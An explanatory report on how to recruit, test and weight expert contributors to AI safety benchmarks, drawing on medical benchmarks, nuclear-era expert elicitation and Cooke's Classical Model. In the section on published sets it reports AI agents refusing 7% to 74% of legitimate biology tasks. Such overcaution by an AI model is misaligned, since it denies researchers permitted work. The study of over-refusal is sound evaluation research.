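# Choosing and weighting expert contributors for AI safety evaluation sets

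## What experts decide when a safety test is built

An AI safety evaluation set is a collection of test items, with rules for scoring the answers, that developers and researchers use to find out whether an AI model behaves harmfully. Each item is a prompt or task with either an answer key or a rubric, which lists what good and bad answers contain. Sets published so that others can compare models are usually called benchmarks. Some cover insults and stereotypes, while others cover jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), hazardous science or bad medical advice.

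Most of these subjects need specialists, because somebody has to know which doses are dangerous before anyone can test whether a chatbot recommends one. The specialists, or contributors, write items, review items that others wrote, and judge models' answers. Two competent teams can therefore build different tests of the same thing, and a model can look safer on one than on the other even if neither team made a mistake. Risk analysts have worked for about fifty years on the related problem of how to choose experts, test them and combine their judgments. No published safety set seems to weight its item writers by tested performance, so the case for using those methods in AI testing rests on argument and on evidence from other fields.

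### One item from idea to score

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical safety benchmark with 100 core cases. Experts shaped the benchmark at nearly every step. The paper illustrates it with a simplified case in which a doctor asks a chatbot what to do about an uncomplicated urinary tract infection.

The team first chose which hazards to test. It started from 4,356 real consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and picked ten of the specialties that doctors consulted most. Three physicians sampled the consultations and chose 149 that they judged detailed and clinically important enough. The team also decided to count both recommending a harmful action and leaving out a needed one as harms, but not wasting money. Counting omissions made a large difference, since they accounted for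 more than 80% of the models' severe errors. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) instead started from 222 questions in which patients sought advice, and physicians assessed 888 answers to them from four chatbots of the time.

Physicians then rewrote each case, changing details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could trace the patient. Next, specialists reviewed twenty machine-written alterations to each case and picked ten that changed how it read without changing the right advice. For the urinary infection, for example, an alteration might add an old knee operation to the patient's history. Every model scored worse on the altered versions. An expert's choice of wording can therefore change a model's score even when the right advice stays the same.

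Specialists from different institutions reviewed each case and its recommended actions, and a case went in only if all of its reviewers independently approved both. They made small changes in 61% of cases, such as adding a missing detail, an extra test or an acceptable alternative. That share is high, given that the material began as one specialist's actual advice to a colleague. Some of the changes removed practices specific to one hospital.

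To build the answer key, the team had eight language models propose good and bad actions for every case. A physician, with help from two models, merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct options. For the urinary infection, the good options include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. The bad ones include opioids for the pain, advanced imaging and a trip to the emergency room. The list limits what the test can detect, because an action that isn't on it can't earn or lose marks.

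Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, gave the harm verdict for each case, judging whether each option was harmful and how badly. They rated the options without seeing each other's ratings. Their nine-point scale combined the World Health Organization's definitions of severity with the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, an established way for panels of doctors to judge whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its harms. A rating of 7 or more means that a doctor should take the action and that omitting it does harm. A rating of 3 or less means that taking the action does harm, and 4 to 6 means uncertain. The harm is mild at 3 and 7, moderate at 2 and 8, and severe at 1 and 9.

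An option counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it dropped one tier. If two of them give the antibiotic a 9 and the third gives it an 8, a chatbot that omits the antibiotic has made a moderate error. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because they consider severe ratings noisy. That is a fair reason, but given the same ratings and chatbot answers, the rule never counts more severe errors than one requiring a single severe rating, and it may count fewer.

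A grading program built from language models scored each answer against the rubric. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78, respectively, on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect). The tested models made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

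### Three kinds of judgment

A physician who rates the emergency room referral a 2 has recalled what the guidelines recommend, guessed how often an infection like this turns serious, and decided how bad a needless hospital visit is compared with a missed complication. The question on the rating form, "do the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm?", requires all three steps, but the rating records only the result. It helps to consider the steps separately.

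- Factual questions with a checkable answer: does the current guideline list this antibiotic as a first choice? Anyone with the guideline can look it up.
- Estimates of uncertain quantities: of a thousand such patients who get no antibiotic, how many will have a kidney infection within a month? The physician does not know the number, but there is one, and a good enough study could find it.
- Value judgments about what counts as harm: is a needless night in the emergency room a harm, or only a waste? How many needless prescriptions are as bad as one missed kidney infection? A study could count both and still leave the question open.

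An organiser can score an expert's track record on factual questions and estimates because the answer exists independently of the expert. For factual questions, the organiser counts the correct answers. The organiser has to score estimates in batches. If a physician gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen, and if the physician states ranges with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, a method from risk analysis, uses such scores to give experts unequal weights.

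No comparable test of accuracy exists for the third kind of decision, the harm rating. An organiser can check whether a physician rates the same option the same way twice, or whether the rating matches those of colleagues. Both checks are worth making, but neither measures accuracy. Wu and colleagues report that the three ratings lay within two points of each other for 95.5% of the options that the panel classed as appropriate or inappropriate. They also call harm ratings subjective. Their specialists, who mostly practise in academic medical centres, agreed closely, but a panel of patients might agree just as closely on different ratings. An organiser can still test the factual beliefs behind a verdict. If a reviewer calls the referral harmless because they believe complications are common, the organiser can check how common complications are.

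The distinction between the first two kinds and the third also helps less than it seems to, because some estimates have a true answer that nobody will ever learn. One example is how much a chatbot's help would raise the chance that a serious attack succeeds. Researchers can recruit volunteers and measure how much a chatbot improves their plans, but nobody will carry out the plans to see how many more of them work. For questions like that, the organiser has to rely on an expert's record on related questions and assume that the skill carries over.

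### Expert elicitation

Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty in the 1970s. American regulators wanted to know how likely a reactor was to fail catastrophically, but there had been far too few such failures to estimate this from past cases. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke the accident into smaller events, gave each one a probability, and used logic diagrams to combine these into an overall probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of these diagrams to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system. Many of the smaller events also lacked data, so the analysts relied heavily on expert judgment for those.

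The Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, dates from 1946, according to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, an account of methods at the European Food Safety Authority. Formal techniques of this sort became popular in engineering after the 1960s. Nuclear analysts then learned, partly by failing, how much it matters how experts are asked. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a large safety study whose organisers first questioned mainly in-house experts and their own project staff. After strong criticism from peer reviewers, the organisers started again with about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories. They trained the experts in judging probabilities, helped them break questions into parts, interviewed them individually and documented the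 roughly 1,000 probability distributions that resulted. Reviewers liked the second attempt much better. It is harder to say whether its estimates were more accurate, because reactor accidents are too rare to check many of them.

Expert elicitation, as it developed from this work, is a documented procedure for drawing judgments from experts and combining them. It is still in official use. *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the need for expert judgment when data are sparse or do not apply, uncertainty is great, or an issue is too complex to model accurately.

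Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, see the growing use of expert elicitation in AI risk work as partly a way to make up for evaluations that miss much of real-world risk. They also warn that elicitation is slow, expensive and open to bias, and that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no data to start from. This creates a circular dependence for anyone building a safety set, because experts estimate AI risks using benchmark results that themselves came from expert judgment.

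*This Is What We Don't Know*, a paper on uncertainty in risk assessment, divides methods for combining expert judgments into behavioural and mathematical aggregation. In behavioural aggregation, the experts must agree on one judgment, usually by talking. In mathematical aggregation, they answer separately and an analyst applies a pooling rule, the simplest of which is the plain average. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public health modellers, classes the Sheffield protocol as behavioural because its experts judge alone and then discuss their reasons until they agree. Cooke's protocol is mathematical. Delphi has elements of both, since participants revise their answers after seeing summaries of the group's, and the organiser then combines the final round mathematically.

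Suppose three doctors estimate the number of kidney infections per thousand untreated patients at 10, 20 and 60. The average is 30. If the doctors discuss their estimates, they may find that the third was thinking of pregnant patients, and the group's estimate will drop for a good reason. But the other two may also defer to the third doctor because of seniority. Averaging the estimates without discussion protects against this deference but doesn't correct the misunderstanding.

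Both families were developed for quantities. The average of 10, 20 and 60 is an estimate of something, but an average of "harmful" and "harmless" may not be. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* suggests that where experts' values differ widely, it may be more appropriate to report their views separately than to merge them. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, distinguish three aims for a study. A census surveys the spread of opinion. A political consensus weights experts by the interests they represent. In a rational consensus, the group agrees on a method in advance and accepts the result as its answer, even if no member privately believes it. People who pool harm verdicts for a safety set are pursuing one of these aims, even if they didn't choose it deliberately.

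### The review of 210 benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, give the broadest picture of how makers of existing sets handle such choices. They reviewed 210 benchmarks and coded each by hand for the risks it covers, how it quantifies them, and how its scores relate to the world outside the test. They counted as AI safety any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so their list includes both HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, and WorldCuisines, a set of questions about food. They present their counts as indicative trends, which is the right way to read counts from such a mixed list.

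They found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or wholly on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Fourteen of these justify the levels by pointing to earlier research, an industry standard or a policy on AI use. The others rely on their authors' judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Seventy-nine benchmarks (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard.

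A pass-fail score includes a judgment of severity, because somebody had to decide where failing begins. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, physicians found 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 5% unsafe. Both rates describe the same answers, but reporting only one would give readers a very different impression from reporting only the other.

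Yu and colleagues hold that safety tests are normative, meaning they assess how a model ought to behave as well as what it can do. They therefore advise benchmark makers to state whose values inform the judgments of harm, whether those of experts, policy documents or affected communities, and to acknowledge contested choices. Their checklist marks this as low effort, requiring only light reporting. One benchmark they examine, AIR 2024, comes close to following this advice, since its makers took their risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies. Readers can at least see where the values came from, and can object that companies write their policies partly to protect themselves.

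Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. They took four severity levels from an existing clinical instrument and, unusually for a safety set, used expert elicitation to turn levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 into the weights 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The step from level 2 to level 3 thus counts six times as much as the step from 0 to 1. This spacing is the experts' judgment, and no later event could show that 0.4 was right and 0.5 wrong, so the weights depend on which experts were asked. Yet when Yu and colleagues coded the features of all 210 benchmarks, they did not include who wrote the items, who judged the answers, or how the makers found these people.

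## Choosing whom to invite

To choose contributors sensibly, an organiser must first list the judgments that the set needs. For the urinary infection case, the list would include what patients ask a chatbot, which drug and dose the guidelines recommend, how often an untreated infection reaches the kidneys, and how bad a needless hospital visit is. A professor of infectious disease may know the guidelines thoroughly but have little idea how worried patients word their questions.

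The organiser then turns the list into a table of roles and fields. For this case it might look like this:

| Judgment | Role | People likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| What patients ask, and which details they leave out | Writing items | Triage nurses, family doctors, patients |
| Which drug and dose is right | Reviewing items and answer keys | Pharmacists and infection specialists from more than one health system |
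| How often an untreated infection spreads | Estimating quantities | Epidemiologists, doctors who treat the complications |
| How bad a needless hospital visit is | Giving harm verdicts | Patients, doctors |

If a row has no names beside it, the organiser can see the gap before sending invitations. The organiser then sets entry criteria, looks for candidates, checks them for conflicts of interest, and records who declined. Setting the criteria is the hardest step, because the usual ones (qualifications, experience, publications and reputation) predict accuracy poorly.

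### Status and accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested these signals in six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated each person in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would do on test questions. The average rating from a person's peers was the measure of status. Everyone then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, discussed the answers as a group, and answered again alone.

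The experts largely agreed about who would do best. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most participants were strangers who had heard only brief introductions. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience (correlations of 0.49 to 0.84). However, status predicted accuracy poorly. Burgman and colleagues measured accuracy as distance from the truth, so a negative correlation means higher-status experts did better. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant.

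Burgman and colleagues conclude that only a test can identify the accurate people, but their results support reputation slightly more than that implies. Nine of the twelve correlations link higher status with greater accuracy, and the workshops were too small to detect a modest effect. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Reputation probably carries some information, but not enough to pick out the best person. The average of a group's answers after discussion did about as well as its best-regarded member, or better, in every workshop but one, where that person did slightly better.

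*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), a later study on the Great Barrier Reef, reports similar results. The researchers asked 76 people to estimate 14 future outcomes, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish on one reef, and scored the estimates when the data came in. Years of experience, self-rated expertise, job title, employer and age did not predict accuracy. People who had published at least one paper or technical report gave somewhat better-calibrated ranges, but publishing more brought no further gain.

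Experts' standing with one another can even be inversely related to their measured performance. *Expert Elicitation*, a set of lecture slides by Aspinall (2013), reports big discrepancies between how reservoir engineers ranked one another and how they ranked on test questions. In a few other risk studies, the two rankings were negatively correlated. In *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008) examined expert panels from a European and American study of nuclear accidents. They measured each expert's standing by counting how many papers by other panel members cited that expert. In two of the six panels they compared, the citation ranking agreed well with the performance ranking. In the panel on early health effects the order was reversed, and the other three showed no clear pattern. They also tried dropping the experts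 whom nobody else on the panel had cited, and warn that doing this before an elicitation might be very dangerous.

Contributors still need some expertise. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* (2024) reports that fingerprint examiners remembered prints substantially better than novices did. But among the 30 examiners in one experiment, the correlation between experience and accuracy was only 0.32 and not statistically significant. Credentials seem to be much better at separating people who know a field from people who don't than at ranking those who know it, which is a reason to use them as a minimum requirement. Hemming and colleagues set a very low minimum, admitting anyone who knew enough to understand the questions. A safety set with dangerous or technical items needs a higher minimum, but once candidates meet it, the organiser learns more from a short test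 on questions with known answers than from a longer CV.

### When experience produces skill

Reputation is a better guide to skill in some jobs than in others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe firefighters who say that a fire would not have spread as far if a certain captain had been there. Kahneman and Klein hold that such peer judgments can distinguish highly competent people from mediocre ones with the same experience. The firefighters have watched their captains at work, whereas some participants in Burgman's workshops had only just met.

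The two psychologists started from opposite experiences of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army, felt sure he could tell who would do well, and then learned from the training school's results that his assessments were nearly worthless. They agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the environment must be predictable enough, and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

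Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but when researchers asked them about particular cases, they described signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used differences between tasks to explain why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics. Shanteau argued that experts do well on stable, repetitive problems that they can break into parts and get feedback on, and badly when conditions keep changing or they have to predict human behaviour. According to lecture slides from UC Irvine, physicians, nurses and auditors appear on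 both Shanteau's list of experts who perform well and the list of those who perform badly. An organiser therefore has to consider the task as well as the profession.

Doctors learn the outcomes of only some medical advice. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may find out when the patient returns, but rarely hears what happened to somebody who followed a chatbot's advice and never came in. For an item about which symptoms need urgent care, the organiser should look for people who treat the complications of delayed care. They may have no special insight into how patients interpret a vague warning, so a nurse who takes calls from the public could be a better choice for an item about that.

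Experts on cyber misuse get unusually good feedback on technical questions. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems, learns within minutes whether attack code works. Estimating how many more attacks would succeed with a chatbot's help is much harder, because it depends on what attackers choose to do and defenders learn only about the attacks they detect. Conditions also change quickly. Jackson and colleagues point out that existing frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, and can't model how fast AI capabilities evolve. Recent hands-on work is therefore a better criterion for inviting experts in this field than seniority.

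Long-range societal harm, such as a gradual concentration of power, meets neither condition, because it has little precedent and nobody has made a hundred such forecasts and seen how they turned out. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current practices continue. The paper rightly describes these figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and there is no track record to show which of the 272 to trust most. An organiser has little reason to favour eminent names for such items. It makes more sense to invite people who reason in different ways, and to break the harm into nearer questions that somebody has had feedback on, such as whether a chatbot's arguments change readers' minds in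 an experiment.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) suggests that important tasks in medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and the evaluation of sensitive content may all meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. This seems optimistic about intelligence analysis, where analysts may wait years to learn whether a judgment was right, or never learn.

### Finding candidates

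The organisers of the nuclear accident study that Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang used chose experts based on their scientific publications, recommendations from a wide range of experts, and experience with earlier studies. Organisers of a safety evaluation set can also recruit through professional bodies and an open call. Each route tends to reach different people. A publication search favours academics, and ranking its results by citations favours older ones. Penetration testers and nurses publish much less, so a professional body is more likely to reach them. An open call finds people whom nobody would have nominated, but it may also attract those with the strongest opinions.

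Hemming and colleagues recruited their 76 participants in several ways. Thirty came through the researchers' own networks, 18 through recommendations by other participants, 16 from a conference, and the rest through word of mouth and contacts made while writing the questions. Accuracy did not clearly differ between these groups, although some were very small. The most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not among those recommended by peers, so relying on nominations alone would have missed them.

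People who were asked to name experts also put forward far more men (85) than women (37). Yet the women who took part were better calibrated. Their 80% confidence ranges, which were somewhat wider than the men's, contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the men. The researchers had no figures on how many men and women work in the field, so they could not tell whether the nominators were biased. They also asked for people who might have some insight without being recognised experts, and received the names of 37 men and 31 women. An organiser can ask that second question too with almost no extra work.

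Many of those invited will not finish. Hemming and colleagues emailed 305 people, of whom 101 agreed, 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. At that rate, an organiser who wants ten contributors in a field has to invite about fifty. Who drops out also matters. If most of the doctors who decline work in crowded public hospitals, the remaining panel may be more optimistic about how quickly a patient can see a doctor. An organiser who logs each invitation, with the person's field, region and employer, their reply, and any reason they gave, can notice this and send more invitations where they are needed.

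### Panel size and shared training

Adding experts helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, their errors are of similar size, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. At *r* = 0, one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and at *r* = 1 they all make the same error. If the variance of one expert's error is *s*², the variance of the error in their average is *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* fully independent experts it would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

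*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With ten experts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent experts is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. Doubling the panel to twenty raises it only to about 3.0, and no panel with that correlation can exceed about 3.3.

Real panels seem to have correlations of about this size. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts, measured by where the true value fell within each expert's stated distribution. Used as a rough substitute for the *r* in the formula, this makes ten experts worth 2.2 independent ones. Experts in larger panels tended to have better-calibrated ranges, but the averages of their best guesses were, if anything, further from the truth. Cooke advises looking for better experts instead of bigger crowds. In the Great Barrier Reef study, the average of all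 58 people who finished was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting ten to twelve per group to allow for dropouts.

The value of an eleventh expert depends heavily on who it is. Adding someone with the same training as the other ten, and the same correlation of 0.3, raises the panel's worth from 2.70 to 2.75 independent experts. Adding an equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to the others' raises it to about 3.2. Even if this person were less accurate, including them would improve the average as long as their errors had no consistent direction and were less than about 2.8 times as large as a typical panel member's.

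Shared training can limit item writers in a similar way, although the formula doesn't apply to them directly because they don't average their work. Five virologists from one laboratory may think of the same few ways to misuse a virus, and a set with fifty of their items might test only those. A writer from another field, such as someone who screens orders for synthetic DNA, might think of others.

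The right answer can vary by region. The best antibiotic for an infection, for example, depends on which bacteria are resistant locally, so it helps to have reviewers from several institutions, as Wu and colleagues did. Including different schools of thought matters most where the evidence is thin. People from affected groups often know how a harm happens in practice. A person who has had an eating disorder may recognise that a harmless-looking question about calories is a request for help with starving. On harm verdicts, which have no answer key, people from affected groups also have a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on their accuracy.

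There is a reasonable case against adding people only for balance. On a factual question or an estimate, a person invited to represent a country or a camp may know too little to help, and an outsider's advantage disappears if their errors are very large or all in one direction. One person can't speak for a continent, and giving two camps one seat each suggests that the evidence is evenly divided when it may not be. The evidence from Cooke's 40 panels is mixed. Where experts disagreed more about whether the true value lay above or below their best guesses, their ranges tended to be better calibrated, but the average of their guesses tended to be worse.

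The table of roles can help decide whom to invite. Everyone on the panel should be there to make a judgment they are qualified to make. A patient, for example, is well qualified to judge how bad a needless hospital visit is, but usually not to check a dose.

### Conflicts of interest

An expert can meet every other criterion and still stand to gain from the result. An employee of an AI developer benefits if the company's model scores well, while someone who sells safety filters benefits if models look dangerous. A researcher who has publicly predicted a hazard may want to find it. Before assigning any work, the organiser can ask each candidate about employers, funding, investments and public positions on the hazard.

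Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would remove many of the people who understand the systems best, so limiting what each person does is more practical. A developer's engineer could check whether an item describes software correctly, since others can verify the answer, but shouldn't decide whether the developer's model has caused harm. Organisers also risk their credibility when they rely on insiders, as the nuclear safety team found when it had to replace its in-house panel.

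Saeri and colleagues disclose that some of their panelists may work for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of individual interests. Averaging dilutes one person's bias in a panel of 272 but not a bias that most of the panel shares, so the organiser also needs to count how many panelists have the same kind of employer or funder.

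### Pay, confidentiality and distressing material

The terms of the work also affect who agrees to do it. Most of the 18 people who withdrew from the Great Barrier Reef study after the first round had taken on too much. Unpaid work is easiest for people whose employers count it as part of the job, such as academics, and hardest for a self-employed tester or a nurse on shifts. But paying by the item rewards writing quickly. Many of Saeri's panelists became co-authors of the paper, which matters much more to a researcher than to a hospital pharmacist.

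Confidentiality can attract some people and put off others. The nuclear accident study published its experts' names and reasoning but not who gave which answer, which it kept on file for peer reviewers. The same arrangement could help a government scientist or a developer's employee answer candidly. Keeping the items themselves secret is a drawback for contributors, because they can't show their work to a future employer.

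Distressing material probably also affects who agrees to contribute. For a set on suicide or child abuse, the people with the most relevant experience may also be the ones the work would hurt most. The invitation should describe what contributors will read, and people should be able to choose their topics and stop without losing pay. If many survivors decline, the log should include that, because the harm verdicts will then come mostly from people who know the subject second-hand.

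### What published sets report about their experts

Papers vary widely in how they describe recruitment. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents refuse dangerous biology requests without also refusing legitimate ones. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 items, of which 46 conceal a hazard and 61 come from published research. The team reviewed the items internally. The paper names the fields covered, including virology, immunology and plant biology, but its methods section does not explain how the team found the experts, what qualified them, whether anyone tested them, what they earned or what interests they had.

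These omissions affect how to read the results. The tested systems refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks, and Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal agent might refuse some of them. How many it would refuse depends on which tasks the writers thought reasonable to include. Biologists who are tired of refusals might choose differently from officials who review hazardous research. Several of the paper's authors work for two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, and the tests ran on LatchBio's platform, so it would help to know how many of the item writers have ties to either company. For security reasons, the team restricts access to the full set and has released only two example items. This makes information about the writers more important, since most outsiders can't judge the items themselves.

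Wu and colleagues give more detail about their medical benchmark, including the kind of institution where its specialists mostly practise. This lets a family doctor in a small town see that few of the specialists work somewhere similar. Goldfarb and colleagues, whose company Forum AI builds automated judges from expert opinion, report that every candidate works through practice cases before joining a panel. This comes closer to testing skill than a list of credentials does.

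## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Risk analysts test experts with seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know but the experts do not. *Questions of interest and calibration questions*, a page from a TU Delft OpenCourseWare online course on expert judgment, contrasts these with the questions of interest, which the organiser needs answered. Cooke and Goossens report that experts overwhelmingly support such tests, and that this sometimes surprises social scientists.

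Suppose an organiser is building a safety set about medicines and poisoning. One seed question might be what percentage of last month's calls to a poison centre led to a hospital visit. The centre has the figure but hasn't published it. A pharmacist on the panel answers with three numbers: 10%, 20% and 35%. Her median is 20%, so she thinks the true figure is as likely to be above 20% as below it. She sees a 5% chance that it is below 10% and a 5% chance that it is above 35%, so she is 90% confident that it is between the two.

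If the centre then reports 24%, her range contains the true value. One success is little evidence of her accuracy, so Cooke's Classical Model scores each expert on many seed questions. The calibration score measures whether the true values fall where the expert's probabilities imply they should, and the information score measures how concentrated those probabilities are.

### The calibration score

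The pharmacist's three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins: below 10%, from 10% to 20%, from 20% to 35%, and above 35%. She has in effect given these bins probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. These probabilities are the same for every question, even though her three numbers change. Over 20 seeds, about one true value should fall in her lowest bin, nine in each of the middle bins and one in the highest.

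The organiser counts how many true values fell in each bin and measures the mismatch. If *N* is the number of seeds, *s* is the share of true values that fell in a bin and *p* is the share that should have, the statistic is

*T* = 2*N* × the sum over the four bins of *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. *T* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart.

The calibration score is a p-value. It is the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would get a *T* at least this large by chance, so 1 is the best score and values near 0 are the worst. If the seeds are independent and numerous, *T* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. There are three because the counts in three bins determine the count in the fourth.

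Suppose a nurse and a toxicologist answer the same 20 seeds as the pharmacist. The true values fall in the nurse's four bins 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, which are the expected counts, so *T* is 0 and the nurse's score is 1. The pharmacist's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2. Her outer bins each add 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and her middle bins each add 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The sum is 0.044, which makes *T* about 1.78 and her score about 0.62. The toxicologist's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Ten of the 20 true values fell outside the toxicologist's ranges, where only two were expected, so *T* is 20.43 and the score is about 0.00014.

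The toxicologist's overconfidence is common. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, plotted the scores of 322 experts from older studies in the TU Delft database. About 73% were below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. An organiser testing specialists for the first time can expect most to do badly.

Small differences between scores mean little. With 20 seeds, a perfectly calibrated expert would get counts of exactly 1, 9, 9 and 1 only about 3% of the time. With ten seeds, an exact match is impossible and the best available score is 0.83. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same ranges for ten seeds and differed only in four of their medians. One scored 0.83 and the other scored 0.39, even though the second expert's four medians were exactly right. This happened because the method counts a true value that equals the median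 as falling in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not ranking experts finely above that level.

The calibration score also doesn't measure how far a guess was from the truth. In a study of Dutch office rents that Cooke and Goossens describe, the medians from a plain average of the experts' distributions were slightly closer to the true rents than those from the performance-weighted combination. The plain average still had the lower calibration score, because only 4 of the 16 true values were above its medians. If an organiser mainly needs accurate single estimates, calibration may be the wrong thing to reward.

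### From scores to weights

An expert could be well calibrated and still not be much use. Somebody who says that between 2% and 90% of calls lead to a hospital visit will usually be right but has told the organiser almost nothing. The information score therefore compares the expert's distribution with a flat one, in which every value in the possible range is equally likely. If *r* is the share of that range that a bin covers, the score for one question is

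the sum over the four bins of *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

and the expert's overall information score is the average across questions. For a percentage, the possible range can simply run from 0 to 100. For other quantities, the organiser takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. An expert's information score therefore depends partly on colleagues' answers, and organisers can't compare it between studies.

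The score measures how tightly an expert concentrates probability, although it is often described as a measure of narrowness. Hanea and Nane give some examples on the scale from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 gets 1.14, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score. But an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 gets 1.15, despite having a range three times as wide as the one from 40 to 60, because that expert has put a 45% probability between 15 and 17.

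The organiser multiplies the two scores and scales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose the nurse's information score is 0.5, the pharmacist's is 1.2 and the toxicologist's is 2.0:

| Expert | Counts in the four bins | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pharmacist | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
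| Toxicologist | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The toxicologist has the highest information score but, by design, almost no weight. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Calibration therefore dominates the product of the two scores, and experts cannot make up for poor calibration by stating very narrow ranges. Information makes more of a difference among well-calibrated experts, which is why the pharmacist ends up ahead of the nurse.

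This formula is somewhat at odds with the advice not to read much into small differences. The nurse's score of 1 and the pharmacist's 0.62 are both good, and the gap comes from two true values that happened to fall in the pharmacist's outer bins. If the organiser treated them as equally calibrated, the nurse's weight would fall from 0.40 to 0.29. The formula is much more trustworthy for separating both of them from the toxicologist.

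The organiser also sets a cut-off and gives a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration score is below it. With this cut-off and many seeds, experts can expect their highest weight only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where the cut-off should be. Cooke describes organisers who set it at 0.05 or 0.01, which would exclude the toxicologist, and others who set it so low that everybody keeps some weight. The organiser can also try every possible cut-off, score each resulting combination on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keep the one that scores best. This usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight.

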